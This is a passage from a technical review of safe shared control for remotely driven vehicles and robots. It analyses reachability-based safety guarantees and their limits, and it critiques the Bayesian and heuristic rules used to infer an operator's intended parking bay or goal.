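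Researchers call this the leaking corner problem. *Guaranteed Completion of Complex Tasks via Temporal Logic Trees and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Jiang, Arfvidsson and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that checks for it by going through the tree and tracking whether each set is exact, possibly too small or possibly too large. A set that is too small only makes the controller stricter than necessary, but one that is too large may include hopeless positions. "Or" adds no error of its own, "and" can make a set too large, and "not" turns a set that is too large into one that is too small. The algorithm detects possible leaking corners but does not repair them.

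The four-variable parking tree from 2020 would fail this check, because its root is an intersection of sets that the researchers calculated separately. The tree may still contain no hopeless positions, but the guarantee that Jiang, Gao and colleagues claim needs a further argument. The original KTH design avoids the problem for its obstacles by excluding them when calculating the routes to the bay.

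In 2024, the researchers tested their method on a simulated car park based on a street junction in Eskilstuna, Sweden. They added the steering angle as a fifth state variable, so the simulated driver could no longer turn the wheels instantly. The car could use the left or right side of the car park to reach one of two empty bays. When something blocked the left side, the controller dropped that branch of the tree and used the right, without building a new tree. Building the original tree took 65 seconds on a powerful desktop computer, but finding the safe commands at each moment took 18 milliseconds on average. Unlike the two parking designs from 2020, this model has no disturbance term, so its guarantee does not cover wheel slip.

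### Why a safe command always remains

A controller that accepts a safe command now could still run out of safe commands later. Recursive feasibility rules this out: if an allowed input exists now, one will exist at every later step. Gao and colleagues state this as a theorem about their guiding controller, with the following premises:

1. The car moves as the model predicts, every disturbance stays within its bounds, and the controller knows the car's exact position.
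2. Each task has a chain of sets, like the one from $X_0$ to $X_2$, that is exactly equivalent to its formula.
3. At the start, the car is in $X_0$ for every task.

The conclusion is that at least one task is achievable at every later step, whatever the operator does.

The printed proof is a few lines long and uses a list of the tasks that are still achievable. This list can never grow. According to the proof, if only one task is left, it will remain achievable, so the list is never empty. With two parking tasks, however, this doesn't rule out losing both in the same step.

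The missing argument comes from the way the controller chooses commands:

1. Suppose that at least one task is achievable at step $k$. The car is then in the set that this task's counter points to. Because of the way the sets are built, at least one command is sure to keep the car there, so the task's safe control set is not empty.
2. Whether the controller passes on the operator's command or corrects it, the executed command is in the safe control set of some task, which may be called task $j$.
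3. By definition, every command in that set keeps the car in the right set for task $j$, whatever the disturbance. Task $j$ is therefore still achievable at step $k+1$.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next step, and to every step after that.

Task $j$ can be different each time. An operator can make P1 unreachable by driving past it, but only with a command that is safe for P2, so no single command can leave both bays unreachable. The completed argument also needs only one task to be achievable at the start, whereas the theorem requires all of them to be.

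The proof does not depend on the operator's skill, the quality of the video, or the belief about which bay the operator wants. If that belief is wrong, the controller may correct a bad command towards the wrong bay, but the correction still cannot take the car into an obstacle.

### Staying within reach of the bay for ever

The theorem proves only that the car can still park, although the abstract of the KTH paper promises "mission completion". If the operator stops in the aisle, the car stays in $X_0$, so the command is safe. The same is true at every later step, so the operator could wait there for ever. The controller would accept every command, but the drive would never satisfy the formula.

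Gao, Abate and colleagues give a four-state example that shows the same gap. The task is to eventually reach the states labelled $o_2$ and remain among them. In one state without this label, an available action leads straight back to the same state. Their algorithm lists this action as allowed every time, so a person could repeat it for ever. This is consistent with their theorem, which guarantees only that a path to completion exists at each step. The theorem also assumes that some policy satisfies the tree, which they acknowledge is hard to check in general.

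One remedy is to allow only commands that make progress towards the target. In a simulated drive past two broken-down vehicles, Gao, Abate and colleagues chose commands that moved the car from the states $i$ steps from the target to those $i-1$ steps away. In the parking example, a rule like this would leave the operator little to decide. A car exactly one metre from the bay would have to drive towards it at the full 0.3 m/s, because at any lower speed a disturbance might keep it out of the next band.

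A deadline gives the operator more freedom. Jiang, Arfvidsson and colleagues calculate a different set for each amount of time remaining, up to 30 seconds. In the simple parking model, the car would have to be within one metre of the bay when 20 steps remain, within half a metre when ten remain, and in the bay when none do. An operator who started one metre away with 30 seconds left could look around for 26 seconds, but would then have to drive to the bay. The researchers prove that the vehicle will complete the task in time if the tree passes their check, the vehicle starts in the root set and every input comes from these shrinking sets.

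A controller that enforces a deadline may not suit remote driving. If the video freezes or somebody walks into the aisle, the operator should be able to stop for as long as necessary, but such a controller would eventually reject the stop command. It seems better to guarantee that the car can always stop safely and to let the operator decide whether it parks.

### When the premises fail

Without the laboratory's motion-capture system, a vehicle has to estimate its own position and the positions of obstacles, and even a small error matters at close range. If a vehicle estimates that a wall is three centimetres away, a possible error of two centimetres would reduce its highest safe speed from 0.1 m/s to zero.

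The limit on disturbances is just as important. If the car approaches the wall at the permitted 0.1 m/s but a wheel slips and pushes it two centimetres instead of the assumed one, it ends up one centimetre inside the wall. The designers could assume larger disturbances, but every extra centimetre makes the bands around the bay a centimetre narrower. At six centimetres, a disturbance could cancel the car's whole movement, so the car might get no closer to the bay. Jiang, Gao and colleagues chose their limits to cover errors caused by tyre friction, among other things, but do not explain how they arrived at the numbers.

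The simple model also checks the car's position only once every 0.2 seconds. The car can move six centimetres between checks, so in the model it could jump over a wall four centimetres thick. Few obstacles are that thin, but a car could also clip the corner of a larger one between checks. Designers can prevent this by treating obstacles as slightly bigger than they are. The theorem also assumes that the car executes each command in the step for which the controller approved it, which may not happen if the network is slow.

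Moving obstacles are a bigger problem. Jiang, Gao and colleagues exclude other physical vehicles from their car park and suggest that an additional controller could deal with them. In the simulation with broken-down vehicles, the road is 150 units long, and the car starts out unaware of the obstacles and can sense them only within 15 units. When it senses one, the controller adds "always avoid this vehicle" to the formula and extends the tree.

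The proof then has to start again from the car's current position. If a child runs into the road closer than the car's stopping distance, no safe command exists, even if one existed a moment earlier. The extended tree also intersects separately calculated sets, so it may have leaking corners.

Hamilton-Jacobi solvers typically store $V$ on a grid, so extra state variables quickly make the calculation too large. With 50 values for each variable, a car with four state variables needs 6.25 million grid points, and one with five needs 312.5 million. Adding a second car's position, heading and speed to the four-variable grid would increase it to about 39 trillion points. The published examples therefore involve one vehicle and a few variables.

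Control barrier functions do not need the grid. They limit how quickly a machine may approach the edge of a safe region, and a controller can usually enforce this by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) cites recent versions that handle hundreds or thousands of safety constraints at once. Its own framework, which is for robot arms, blends the operator's commands with the automation's, then adjusts the result to satisfy the constraints. For a vehicle, someone would still have to find a suitable function and show that the brakes and steering are always strong enough to enforce the limit.

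### Guarantees that rely on a model of the operator

The KTH guarantee covers every possible input, including those of an operator who has fallen asleep on the steering wheel. Because it is based on the worst case, it can be very restrictive near an object that moves unpredictably. The car would have to be able to avoid every place the object might go, however unlikely.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) instead guarantees a minimum probability of success. Calculating that probability requires a model of how the operator is likely to behave. In one simulation, a person steers a wheelchair across a room to an exit while a robot vacuum cleaner moves around at random. The room is a grid, and the operator model assigns a probability to each command in each situation. The researchers learned these probabilities from recorded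 commands using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. Five people took part in the wheelchair study, and three others planned surveillance flights for a simulated drone.

The method then calculates a combined behaviour that reaches the required probability while differing as little as possible from the modelled operator's own. The combined probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

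$$\sigma_{ha}(s,a) = b(s)\,\sigma_h(s,a) + (1-b(s))\,\sigma_a(s,a)$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the model of the operator, $\sigma_a$ is the automation's behaviour, and $b(s)$ is the weight given to the operator in that state. (This $b$ has nothing to do with the belief $b_k$.)

The proof applies to the modelled operator, who may differ from the real one. Suppose $b(s) = 0.1$ next to the vacuum cleaner. If the modelled operator chooses the dangerous command 10% of the time and the automation never does, the wheelchair carries it out 1% of the time. If a tired operator chooses it every time, the figure rises to 10%, and the calculated guarantee no longer holds.

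More data can make the model more accurate. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that it takes 1,060 demonstrations to be 99% sure that the learned model's probability of success is within 0.05 of the true value. By the same formula, halving that error would take about 4,240. But the formula assumes that the samples are independent and that the person's behaviour doesn't change. One steering command usually depends on the one before, and an operator may drive differently after three hours at the desk, so the true number is probably higher.

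### Safety limits that depend on the inferred goal

In *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy* (He, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2021), the inferred goal determines where the machine may go. A person pushes on a simulated robot arm with two joints, and the controller estimates which of three regions the person wants to reach. It then moves the arm to the most probable region while avoiding the other two. A change in the estimate can therefore change which regions are forbidden.

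The controller guides the arm through a chain of overlapping zones. It can keep the arm within each zone despite any push up to a fixed limit, so this part of the guarantee doesn't depend on how the person behaves. In effect, the controller resists the push as a disturbance while also using it to infer the goal.

If the inference is wrong, the arm may enter a region that the person's real task forbids, even though the controller classifies the movement as safe. It will still avoid the three fixed obstacles and the robot's own base, which are forbidden for every goal. In the demonstration, the first pushes were sometimes ambiguous, but the inference settled before the arm reached a wrong region. This evidence is encouraging but limited because it comes from a simulation in which someone used a keyboard to choose the direction of a one-newton force.

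The inferred goal can also change when the arm is halfway along a route that is no longer allowed. He et al. solved this by calculating three extra chains that connect the midpoints of the original routes, so the arm can switch without crossing a forbidden region. This takes much more calculation as the number of possible goals grows. Connecting every pair of goals takes three routes for three goals but 45 for ten, before adding any chains between the routes.

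An equivalent rule in the KTH car park would treat P2 as an obstacle whenever the controller inferred that the operator wanted P1. Gao and colleagues' controller instead accepts a safe command towards P2, however high a probability it assigns to P1. This makes sense for parking, because entering the wrong bay wastes only a little time. Limits that depend on the goal are more useful where the wrong destination is dangerous. For example, a remotely driven lorry might be allowed into a pedestrian area only to make a delivery there. It would be safer to ask the operator to confirm the delivery than to open the area based on an inference.

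## How an operator's inputs become evidence about the goal

An operator's steering commands don't directly specify which bay they want, so the controller has to infer it. To make this possible, its designers must assume how operators tend to steer when they want P1 and when they want P2. These assumptions make up the observation model, which gives the probability of each operator input given each goal.

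### Bayes' rule for two bays

Bayes' rule combines the observation model with the current belief:

$$b_{k+1}(i) = \frac{P(u_k^H \mid x_k, i)\; b_k(i)}{\sum_j P(u_k^H \mid x_k, j)\; b_k(j)}$$

Here $P(u_k^H \mid x_k, i)$ is the probability that an operator who wants goal $i$ gives the command $u_k^H$ when the car is in state $x_k$. The denominator makes the new beliefs add up to 1. (Steering commands vary continuously, so these are strictly probability densities, but the calculation is the same.)

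With two bays, the rule is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{b_{k+1}(1)}{b_{k+1}(2)} = \frac{P(u_k^H \mid x_k, 1)}{P(u_k^H \mid x_k, 2)} \times \frac{b_k(1)}{b_k(2)}$$

Suppose that at one point in the aisle, 60% of operators who want P1 turn left, but only 15% of those who want P2 do. A left turn then multiplies the odds of P1 over P2 by four. If the two were equally likely before the turn, P1 is now 80% likely. Probabilities of 6% and 1.5% would give the same result, because only their ratio matters. If both groups turned left equally often, a left turn would not change the odds, however sharp it was.

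Two controllers that start from the same belief and apply Bayes' rule to the same commands can therefore disagree only if their observation models differ. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2021) shows how large the difference can be. Four experienced operators remotely steered a simulated wheeled robot. In a scenario where they had to drive around obstacles to reach the intended goal, an observation model based on the angle to each goal and the length of the route there picked the right goal 94% of the time. Two earlier methods that use straight-line distance were right 54% and 18% of the time. In the simplest scenario, one of those earlier methods was slightly more accurate, at 89% against 85%.

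Route length isn't always enough to identify the goal. In a third scenario, two goals were about equally far away and the robot started out facing the wrong one. Accuracy fell to 68%, but rose to 91% when the operators could click on their goal on a map.

### The volume rule

The KTH controller uses a much cruder test. It checks whether the operator's command lies in the safe control set for each bay, and sets $o_k(i)$ to 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. It then multiplies each belief by the volume of the set:

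$$b_{k+1}(i) = \frac{o_k(i)\, b_k(i)\, \big(\mathrm{vol}(U_{i,k}) + \varepsilon\big)}{\sum_j o_k(j)\, b_k(j)\, \big(\mathrm{vol}(U_{j,k}) + \varepsilon\big)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. A command in the parking example has two velocity components, so the "volume" is an area. All the commands that the car can carry out form a square of 0.6 by 0.6, with an area of 0.36.

Gao and colleagues present this as an application of Bayes' rule, with the volume in place of the observation model. A command's direction does not matter as long as the command stays within the set. If the sets for both bays contain a sharp turn towards P1 and a sharp turn away from it, the two turns have the same effect on the belief.

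Suppose that the belief is even, the set for P1 has an area of 0.12, the set for P2 has an area of 0.24, and the operator's command fits both. Ignoring the tiny $\varepsilon$, the new belief in P1 is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.12}{0.5 \times 0.12 + 0.5 \times 0.24} = \frac{1}{3}$$

and the belief in P2 is 2/3. A simple observation model gives the opposite result. If operators choose uniformly from the commands that fit their goal, the probability density of any one command is 1/0.12 for P1 and 1/0.24 for P2. Bayes' rule then gives 2/3 for P1 and 1/3 for P2.

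The reversal is easiest to understand if every command that fits P1 also fits P2, and twice as many commands fit P2. An operator who wants P1 will always choose a command that fits both, while an operator who wants P2 and chooses at random among the commands that fit it will do so only half the time. A command that fits both is therefore mild evidence for P1.

The gap widens quickly if the areas stay the same and the next commands also fit both bays:

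| Rule | Belief in P2 after one command | After five commands |
|---|---|---|
| Volume rule | 67% | 97% |
| Bayes' rule with uniform choice | 33% | 3% |
| Membership only, ignoring volume | 50% | 50% |

Under the volume rule, the odds for P2 double with each command and reach 32 to 1 after five. At KTH's rate of five commands a second, the controller would treat P2 as almost certain after one second, even though every command fitted both bays.

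Uniform choice is also an unrealistic model of steering. Few operators pick at random from all the safe commands, and successive commands resemble each other, so five commands are not five independent pieces of evidence. But uniform choice is a valid observation model, because the probabilities of all the commands for a goal add up to 1. Using the volume itself as a constant density would give totals of 0.0144 over P1's set and 0.0576 over P2's, and no common scaling factor could make both totals equal 1.

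### Does an easier task deserve more belief?

Gao and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a larger set makes a task easier to complete, and that operators are more likely to choose an easier task. The second claim is plausible, since many drivers would prefer a broad bay to a narrow one. However, that preference affects what people choose before they start steering, so it belongs in the initial belief. If operators favour the easier bay by two to one, the controller should start with a probability of 2/3 for that bay and 1/3 for the other, and keep that belief until a command distinguishes them.

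The volume rule instead applies the preference again at every step, so its result depends on how often the controller runs. With the same areas and the same operator input, but steps of 0.1 seconds instead of 0.2, it would make ten updates in the first second and reach 99.9%.

The rule would still be wrong if operators kept reconsidering. If an operator chose a bay afresh at every step, always favouring the easier one by two to one, the right belief for that bay would stay at 2/3.

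The volume of a safe control set is also not a very good measure of ease, because it reflects how much freedom the operator has at that moment. That freedom may be the same for both bays in an open aisle, even if one of them is hard to enter.

Changes in the sets' volumes may carry some information about the goal. If the car drives past P1 and fewer commands keep that bay achievable, P1's set shrinks and the belief moves towards P2. But the layout of the car park can also change the sets. In the KTH trial, the beliefs swung back and forth for over a second, which Gao and colleagues attribute to large changes in the volumes. Such swings could occur even if the operator's plan did not change.

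### One slip can rule out a bay

A command outside a bay's set has a far stronger effect. Suppose the belief in P1 is 99% and the operator jerks the wheel, producing a command that fits only P2. Then $o_k(1)$ is zero, so the belief in P1 drops to zero. Every later update multiplies that zero, so the belief stays there even if the car can still reach P1 and the operator steers straight towards it. Restoring the belief would need an additional mechanism.

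If a command fits neither set, both values of $o_k$ are zero and the rule divides zero by zero. The constant $\varepsilon$ doesn't prevent this, because $o_k$ multiplies it too. Yet the printed algorithm updates the belief at every step, including steps where it corrects the operator. Such commands occurred in the experiment, but Gao and colleagues don't explain how their software handled them. The simplest solution would be to leave the belief unchanged.

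A better solution is to allow for mistakes in the observation model. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) does this for people whose actions sometimes go wrong, such as someone who drops a block by accident or walks a step too far. For the parking example, a designer might assume that a share $s$ of commands are slips, spread evenly over the whole square, and that the rest are spread evenly over the set for the operator's goal:

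$$P(u \mid x_k, i) = (1-s)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[u \in U_{i,k}]}{\mathrm{vol}(U_{i,k})} + \frac{s}{0.36}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[u \in U_{i,k}]$ equals 1 if the command is in the set and 0 otherwise. With $s = 0.05$ and the same areas as before, a command that fits only P2 lowers the belief in P1 from 50% to about 3%, so later commands can raise it again. A command that fits neither set is equally probable under both goals, so it leaves the belief unchanged. The 5% is illustrative, and a designer would need recordings of real operators to estimate $s$.

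### The bay the car can reach soonest

The KTH group used another rule in a second remote-parking design. Jiang, Gao and colleagues, in *Human-Centered Design for Safe Teleoperation of Connected Vehicles*, calculate the shortest time in which the car could park in each empty bay. The bay with the shortest time gets a belief of 1 and all the others get 0. (The printed formula counts time backwards from the target, so the times are negative. Read literally, it selects the bay that takes longest, but the text makes the intention clear.)

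This rule uses only the car's position, heading and speed, not the operator's current command, so it picks a bay before the operator touches the wheel. Steering changes that choice only once it has moved or turned the car enough to make another bay quicker to reach.

The rule also cannot represent uncertainty. If one bay is 5.0 seconds away and another 5.1, it still assigns them beliefs of 1 and 0, and a small movement can reverse these values. However, because the rule doesn't use earlier beliefs, it can return to a bay that it had assigned zero a moment before.

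If an operator wants the farther of two bays, the system will infer the wrong one for the first part of the drive, and perhaps for most of it. This matters less if the operator asks for help only at the end, when the car is probably closest to the right bay. The researchers tried the system with two people but did not measure whether it inferred the intended bay. Jiang and colleagues list a richer inference method as future work.

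### Better commands are more likely

Noisy-rational choice takes account of how good a command is for each goal. Like the formula for learning driving preferences from pairs of drives, it assumes that people mostly choose well and that worse mistakes are rarer. The probability of a command falls exponentially with its cost:

$$P(u \mid x, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, Q_g(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{-\beta\, Q_g(x,u')}}$$

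$Q_g(x,u)$ is the total cost of giving command $u$ in state $x$ and then continuing to goal $g$. The number $\beta$ represents how consistently people choose good commands. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best one.

Suppose that an operator midway between the bays can turn left towards P1, turn right towards P2 or go straight on. The cost is the extra time, in seconds, that each command adds to the journey. Starting from an even belief, one command has the following effect:

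| Command | Extra time to P1 | Extra time to P2 | Belief in P1 if $\beta = 0.1$ | If $\beta = 1$ | If $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 2 | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Straight on | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 45% | 12% | 0.2% |

Unlike the volume rule, this model distinguishes a turn towards a bay from a turn away from it, even if both are safe. It gives every command a nonzero probability under every goal, so no single command can rule out a goal, and a command outside both safe control sets doesn't cause division by zero. A very large $\beta$ can still effectively rule out a goal, because one mistaken command can push the belief in it so close to zero that it takes a lot of evidence to recover.

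Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, used this approach to help people control a robot arm. They wrote the cost function by hand. The cost per moment is constant far from the target and falls steadily to zero close to it. They chose this shape because people moved quickly at a distance and slowed down to align the robot's hand. The function was also simple enough for the system to update its inference and move the arm 50 times a second.

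The cost function determines what counts as evidence about the goal. With this one, the belief that an object is the goal rises while the hand stays close to it, because the cost is lowest there. A parking controller with the same cost function would come to favour P1 if the operator stopped beside it to wait for a frozen picture to recover.

The method can also allow for several ways of reaching the same goal. In one example, a ball has 16 possible grasps, each with its own cost, and all 16 contribute to the probability that the ball is the goal. A car could likewise enter a bay forwards or in reverse. If the model included both, it would no longer treat driving past P1 to back into it as a mistake by an operator who wants P1.

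### When mistakes are not random

An operator's mistakes may follow a pattern that the model leaves out. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this on simulated people with different kinds of irrational behaviour, in decision problems that included a driving task. Inference worked much better when the algorithm knew the kind of irrationality than when it assumed everyone was noisily rational. The wrong assumption harmed inference more than the differences between the kinds of irrationality did.

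In one of its examples, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away to notice. A noisy-rational model infers that the larger reward cannot be worth much more to that person. The same error could occur with a remote operator if the camera shows P2 but not P1. The operator would drive towards P2, the only visible bay, and the controller would treat this as a preference for P2. Delay could also cause systematic mistakes, such as steering too late at every bend.

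How much error the model can tolerate depends on the kind of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the related problem of trying to infer everything a person values from their behaviour. Under its stricter criterion, the noisy-rational model tolerates a wrong value of $\beta$ but no other error, while a model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error at all. This fits the table above, where changing $\beta$ affects the controller's confidence but not which bay it favours. Confidence still matters, since a controller with 99.8% confidence after one turn may start helping too early.

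*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fail to make the best choice, and recommends richer models. But each type of mistake added to the model is another possible explanation for the same command, and a few seconds of steering may not be enough for the controller to tell these explanations apart.

### The forestry-machine study

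In *Assisting Operators of Articulated Machinery with Optimal Planning and Goal Inference*, Yousefi, Losey and Sharf compared a noisy-rational method for inferring the operator's goal with a simple rule that the nearest target is always the goal. Eleven participants with little or no relevant experience used a gamepad to drive a simulated feller-buncher, a machine that cuts trees, gathers them with a long arm and carries them to a storage point. The four possible goals were three places with trees and the storage point.

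The nearest-target rule fails whenever the arm swings past one target on its way to another. To reduce this problem, the researchers also used the fact that people slow down when they intend to stop. The estimated probability of a goal is the product of a noisy-rational term based on the distance to the goal and a term based on how fast the arm is turning. The algorithm selects a goal only if this product exceeds 0.5.

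The researchers judged the new method's inference accurate throughout the task for seven of the eleven participants. In one case, an operator moved the arm past two targets on the way to the storage point. The nearest-target rule selected each target in turn, while the new method selected nothing until the arm approached the storage point. For the other four participants, the new method sometimes chose the nearest target when the person was heading for another. One of them slowed down near the storage point on the way to a tree, and the method briefly mistook the storage point for the goal. It corrected this mistake much faster than the nearest-target rule did.

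The formulas suggest a more modest reading of the result, in which the algorithm in effect picks the nearest target once the arm slows down. The noisy-rational term depends only on distance and always ranks the nearest target first. The speed term is the same for every target, so it cannot change the order. With the published settings, it is almost 1 when the arm turns at 20 degrees per second and almost 0 at 40.

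The algorithm failed with people who always drove slowly because their speed never rose above the threshold that would have made it wait. Yousefi and colleagues found the settings by trial and error and used the same ones for everybody, although they expect a practical system would learn them for each user. A remote driver may also slow down for reasons unrelated to the goal, such as a poor picture or a tight gap beside an obstacle.

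The study does not report overall accuracy. It treated the place where the person next cut or unloaded trees as the true goal, which misses changes of mind along the way. The results support using speed as a cue, but they are weak evidence of how well noisy-rational inference works when the cost of each command differs enough between goals to tell them apart.

### Gaze and other signals

An operator's eyes may indicate a goal before the machine has moved far. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) combined gaze with joystick direction to infer which of six objects a person wanted a robot arm to pick up. An eye tracker on the monitor recorded where the person looked, and the software kept only steady looks of at least a tenth of a second.

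For each object, the method calculates how well the joystick direction fits and how well the gaze fits, then multiplies the two probabilities. It also smooths the update:

$$b_t(g) = 0.2\, b_{t-1}(g) + 0.8\, b_{t-1}(g)\, P(M_t \mid g)\, P(Z_t \mid g)$$

where $M_t$ is the motion signal and $Z_t$ is the gaze. (The results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.) The first term carries over a fifth of the old belief, so a stray glance cannot reduce an object's probability to zero. The system then gives more help as the belief becomes less spread out.

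Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that joystick and gaze inputs are independent once the goal is known. But people tend to look where they are steering, so the method may count the same evidence twice and overestimate how likely a goal is. Twenty participants picked up objects much faster with this method than with two other assistance methods, but this does not show how much gaze contributed. Genua and colleagues plan to compare their method with a version that uses motion alone. Gaze could be more ambiguous in driving, because drivers also look at obstacles to avoid them.

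Other recent predictors use still more information. One, described in the overview by Jia and colleagues, uses tracked hand and head movements to predict what a person will grasp and where they will put it. Such systems can learn patterns that nobody would write into a formula, but their confident errors are harder to diagnose. *GUIDER* (2026), which concerns remotely operated robot arms, argues that a predictor must therefore include an explicit estimate of its confidence. Much less of this work concerns remotely operated vehicles. *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach to Operator Intent Recognition* (2023) found that most published research on operators' intent was about assistive robots and autonomous driving.

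### Predicting a region instead of a goal

A mobile robot on a search mission may have no list of goals to choose from, because the operator discovers them along the way. In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) predict a region instead. Their robot starts along its own path to a known final destination. When the operator steers it off that path, the software predicts a cone-shaped area ahead that should contain the next stretch of the operator's route.

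If $x$ is the distance straight ahead and $y$ the distance to the side, the cone contains the points with

$$0 \le x \le h, \qquad |y| \le \frac{r}{h}\,x$$

The cone's height $h$ determines how far ahead the prediction reaches, and $r$ is half the cone's width at the far end. A neural network takes as input the nearby obstacles, the final destination, the robot's current plan and the path driven under the operator's control. Every half second, it determines whether the robot needs a new plan and, if so, how long and wide the cone should be. The robot picks the obstacle-free point on the far edge of the cone that is closest to its final destination, plans a path there, and continues to the destination. The operator can then let go of the joystick if the new path looks right.

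The cone points along the sum of the last 20 movements between recorded positions, which is a straight line from the oldest position to the newest. If an operator drives ten steps north and then ten steps east, the cone points north-east, although the robot is now heading east. Sudden changes of plan, reversing, and taking a look in one direction before committing to another are common in a car park, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles with them.

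The network learned entirely from artificial drives. A program generated varied routes around obstacles, including loops that temporarily led away from the destination. On 256 test drives, the robot's planned path was on average 0.88 metres from the simulated operator's, compared with 1.32 metres when the robot only recalculated the shortest route every half second. The same program generated the training and test drives, so these figures do not measure how well the network predicts real people.

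Ten people then used the system to guide a small robot around a five-metre-square area, where they had to find three markers before going to the final destination. They spent an average of 52 seconds steering, compared with 130 seconds under direct control. A hand-written rule for the size of the cone cut the average to 57 seconds, so most of the saving did not depend on the neural network. Every participant used direct control first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

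The cone does not provide a belief over particular goals, so the KTH controller could not use it directly to choose between P1 and P2. It seems more suitable for getting a vehicle past an unexpected obstruction, where the operator's next move matters more than a named destination.

### Why the original command matters

Once a controller starts correcting commands, the vehicle's movement reflects both the operator's decisions and the controller's. Suppose the belief is 40% for P1 and 60% for P2, and the operator gives a command that fits neither bay. The controller replaces it with one that fits only P2. If the volume rule then treated the replacement as evidence, the belief in P1 would fall to zero, although the operator had done nothing to favour P2.

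Some methods simplify the calculation by comparing only the starting position with the current one. This works if the person alone moved the machine, but with assistance it credits the person with the robot's movements too. Javdani and colleagues describe this as positive feedback, in which a robot becomes more confident about the goals it already considers likely. They avoid it by calculating the probability of each original input in the state where the person gave it, and multiplying those probabilities.

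Gao and colleagues also use the original command to decide which bays remain possible, but the volumes in their rule depend on the car's position, which earlier corrections may have changed. A correction towards P2 could shrink P1's set and so increase the belief in P2 at the next step. The time-to-reach rule has no protection against this feedback. When the automation drives towards the bay it can reach soonest, the time to reach that bay falls further, which seems to confirm the inference.

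The forestry algorithm also uses the machine's movement as input, which caused no problem in the study because the algorithm gave the operator no assistance. It would cause a problem in a system like the one in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023), where a feller-buncher's operator and automation share control. Genua and colleagues define their motion signal as the joystick's direction in one place but describe it as the arm's motion in others, and the two differ whenever the assistance is moving the arm.

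Even the original command can mislead if the operator reacts to the assistance. Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer as though there were no assistance. If the car turns towards P2 when the operator wants P1, an operator who fights the turn provides strong evidence for P1, but one who gives up and lets the car go will make P2 look like the intended goal.

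## How quickly a goal or preference can be inferred

A controller can help the operator park in P1 only while the car can still get there. In the KTH trial, the car could no longer reach P1 after 4.6 seconds, so a controller would have had to infer the operator's goal within 23 commands. Whether that is enough depends on how differently people steer towards the two bays and how certain the inference must be.

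### Three ways to time an inference

Suppose that the operator wants P1 and that the controller may rely on its guess once the belief in a bay reaches 95%. At least three different times could count as the speed of the inference:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Crossing time | The first step at which the belief in P1 is 95% or more |
| Settling time | The first step after which the belief in P1 never drops below 95% again |
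| Elimination time | The first step at which the car can no longer reach any other bay |

If the belief in P1 reaches 96% after one second, falls to 40% and passes 95% for good after three seconds, the crossing time is one second and the settling time is three. A method whose belief fluctuates can therefore have a very short crossing time. The settling time is a fairer measure, but it can only be determined after the drive is over.

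A common compromise is to require the prediction to hold for a short while. Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation*, require half a second. They tested a system called GUIDER on 25 simulated trials in which five people drove a wheeled robot and used its arm. They report how much time was left when the prediction became confident, which is more useful than the time already spent, because it shows how long the assistance would have had to act. When the shape of the objects limited how the arm could grasp them, GUIDER had a median of 23.6 seconds left, compared with 7.8 seconds for an earlier method. (The abstract describes this as recognising the goal "three times earlier", but it is the remaining time that is three times as long.)

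*GUIDER*, a follow-up with a real robot arm, reports a confident prediction after 3.7 seconds, with 49.6 seconds left before the first attempt to grasp. These figures come from replayed recordings of one operator, who held the arm still for ten seconds before each of the 20 manipulation steps while the software analysed the scene. The analysis took almost five seconds on average. A moving car would have to run it while driving, and the KTH car, at 0.3 m/s, would travel about 1.5 metres in that time.

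### How much one command reveals

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds at every step, so the logarithm of the odds is a running total. After $n$ commands,

$$\log\frac{b_n(1)}{b_n(2)} = \log\frac{b_0(1)}{b_0(2)} + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\log\frac{P(u_k^H \mid x_k, 1)}{P(u_k^H \mid x_k, 2)}$$

Each term in the sum is the evidence from one command. In the earlier example, 60% of operators who want P1 turn left at one point, but only 15% of those who want P2 do. A left turn there adds $\log 4$, or 1.39, to the total for P1, and any other command subtracts 0.75. If the operator wants P1, the command therefore adds $0.6 \times 1.39 - 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.53$ on average.

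This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two patterns of steering. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (2013) gives the general definition for two probability distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$D(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) = \sum_u p_1(u)\,\log\frac{p_1(u)}{p_2(u)}$$

The divergence is zero if operators steer identically towards both bays, and it grows as their steering becomes more distinct. It is infinite if operators who want P1 sometimes give a command that the model treats as impossible for P2, because one such command rules out P2. The KTH controller's membership test treats some commands as impossible in this way.

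If each command adds $D$ on average, $n$ commands add about $nD$. Let $R$ be the odds that the controller requires, divided by the odds it starts with. It reaches them when $nD$ equals $\log R$, so

$$n \approx \frac{\log R}{D}$$

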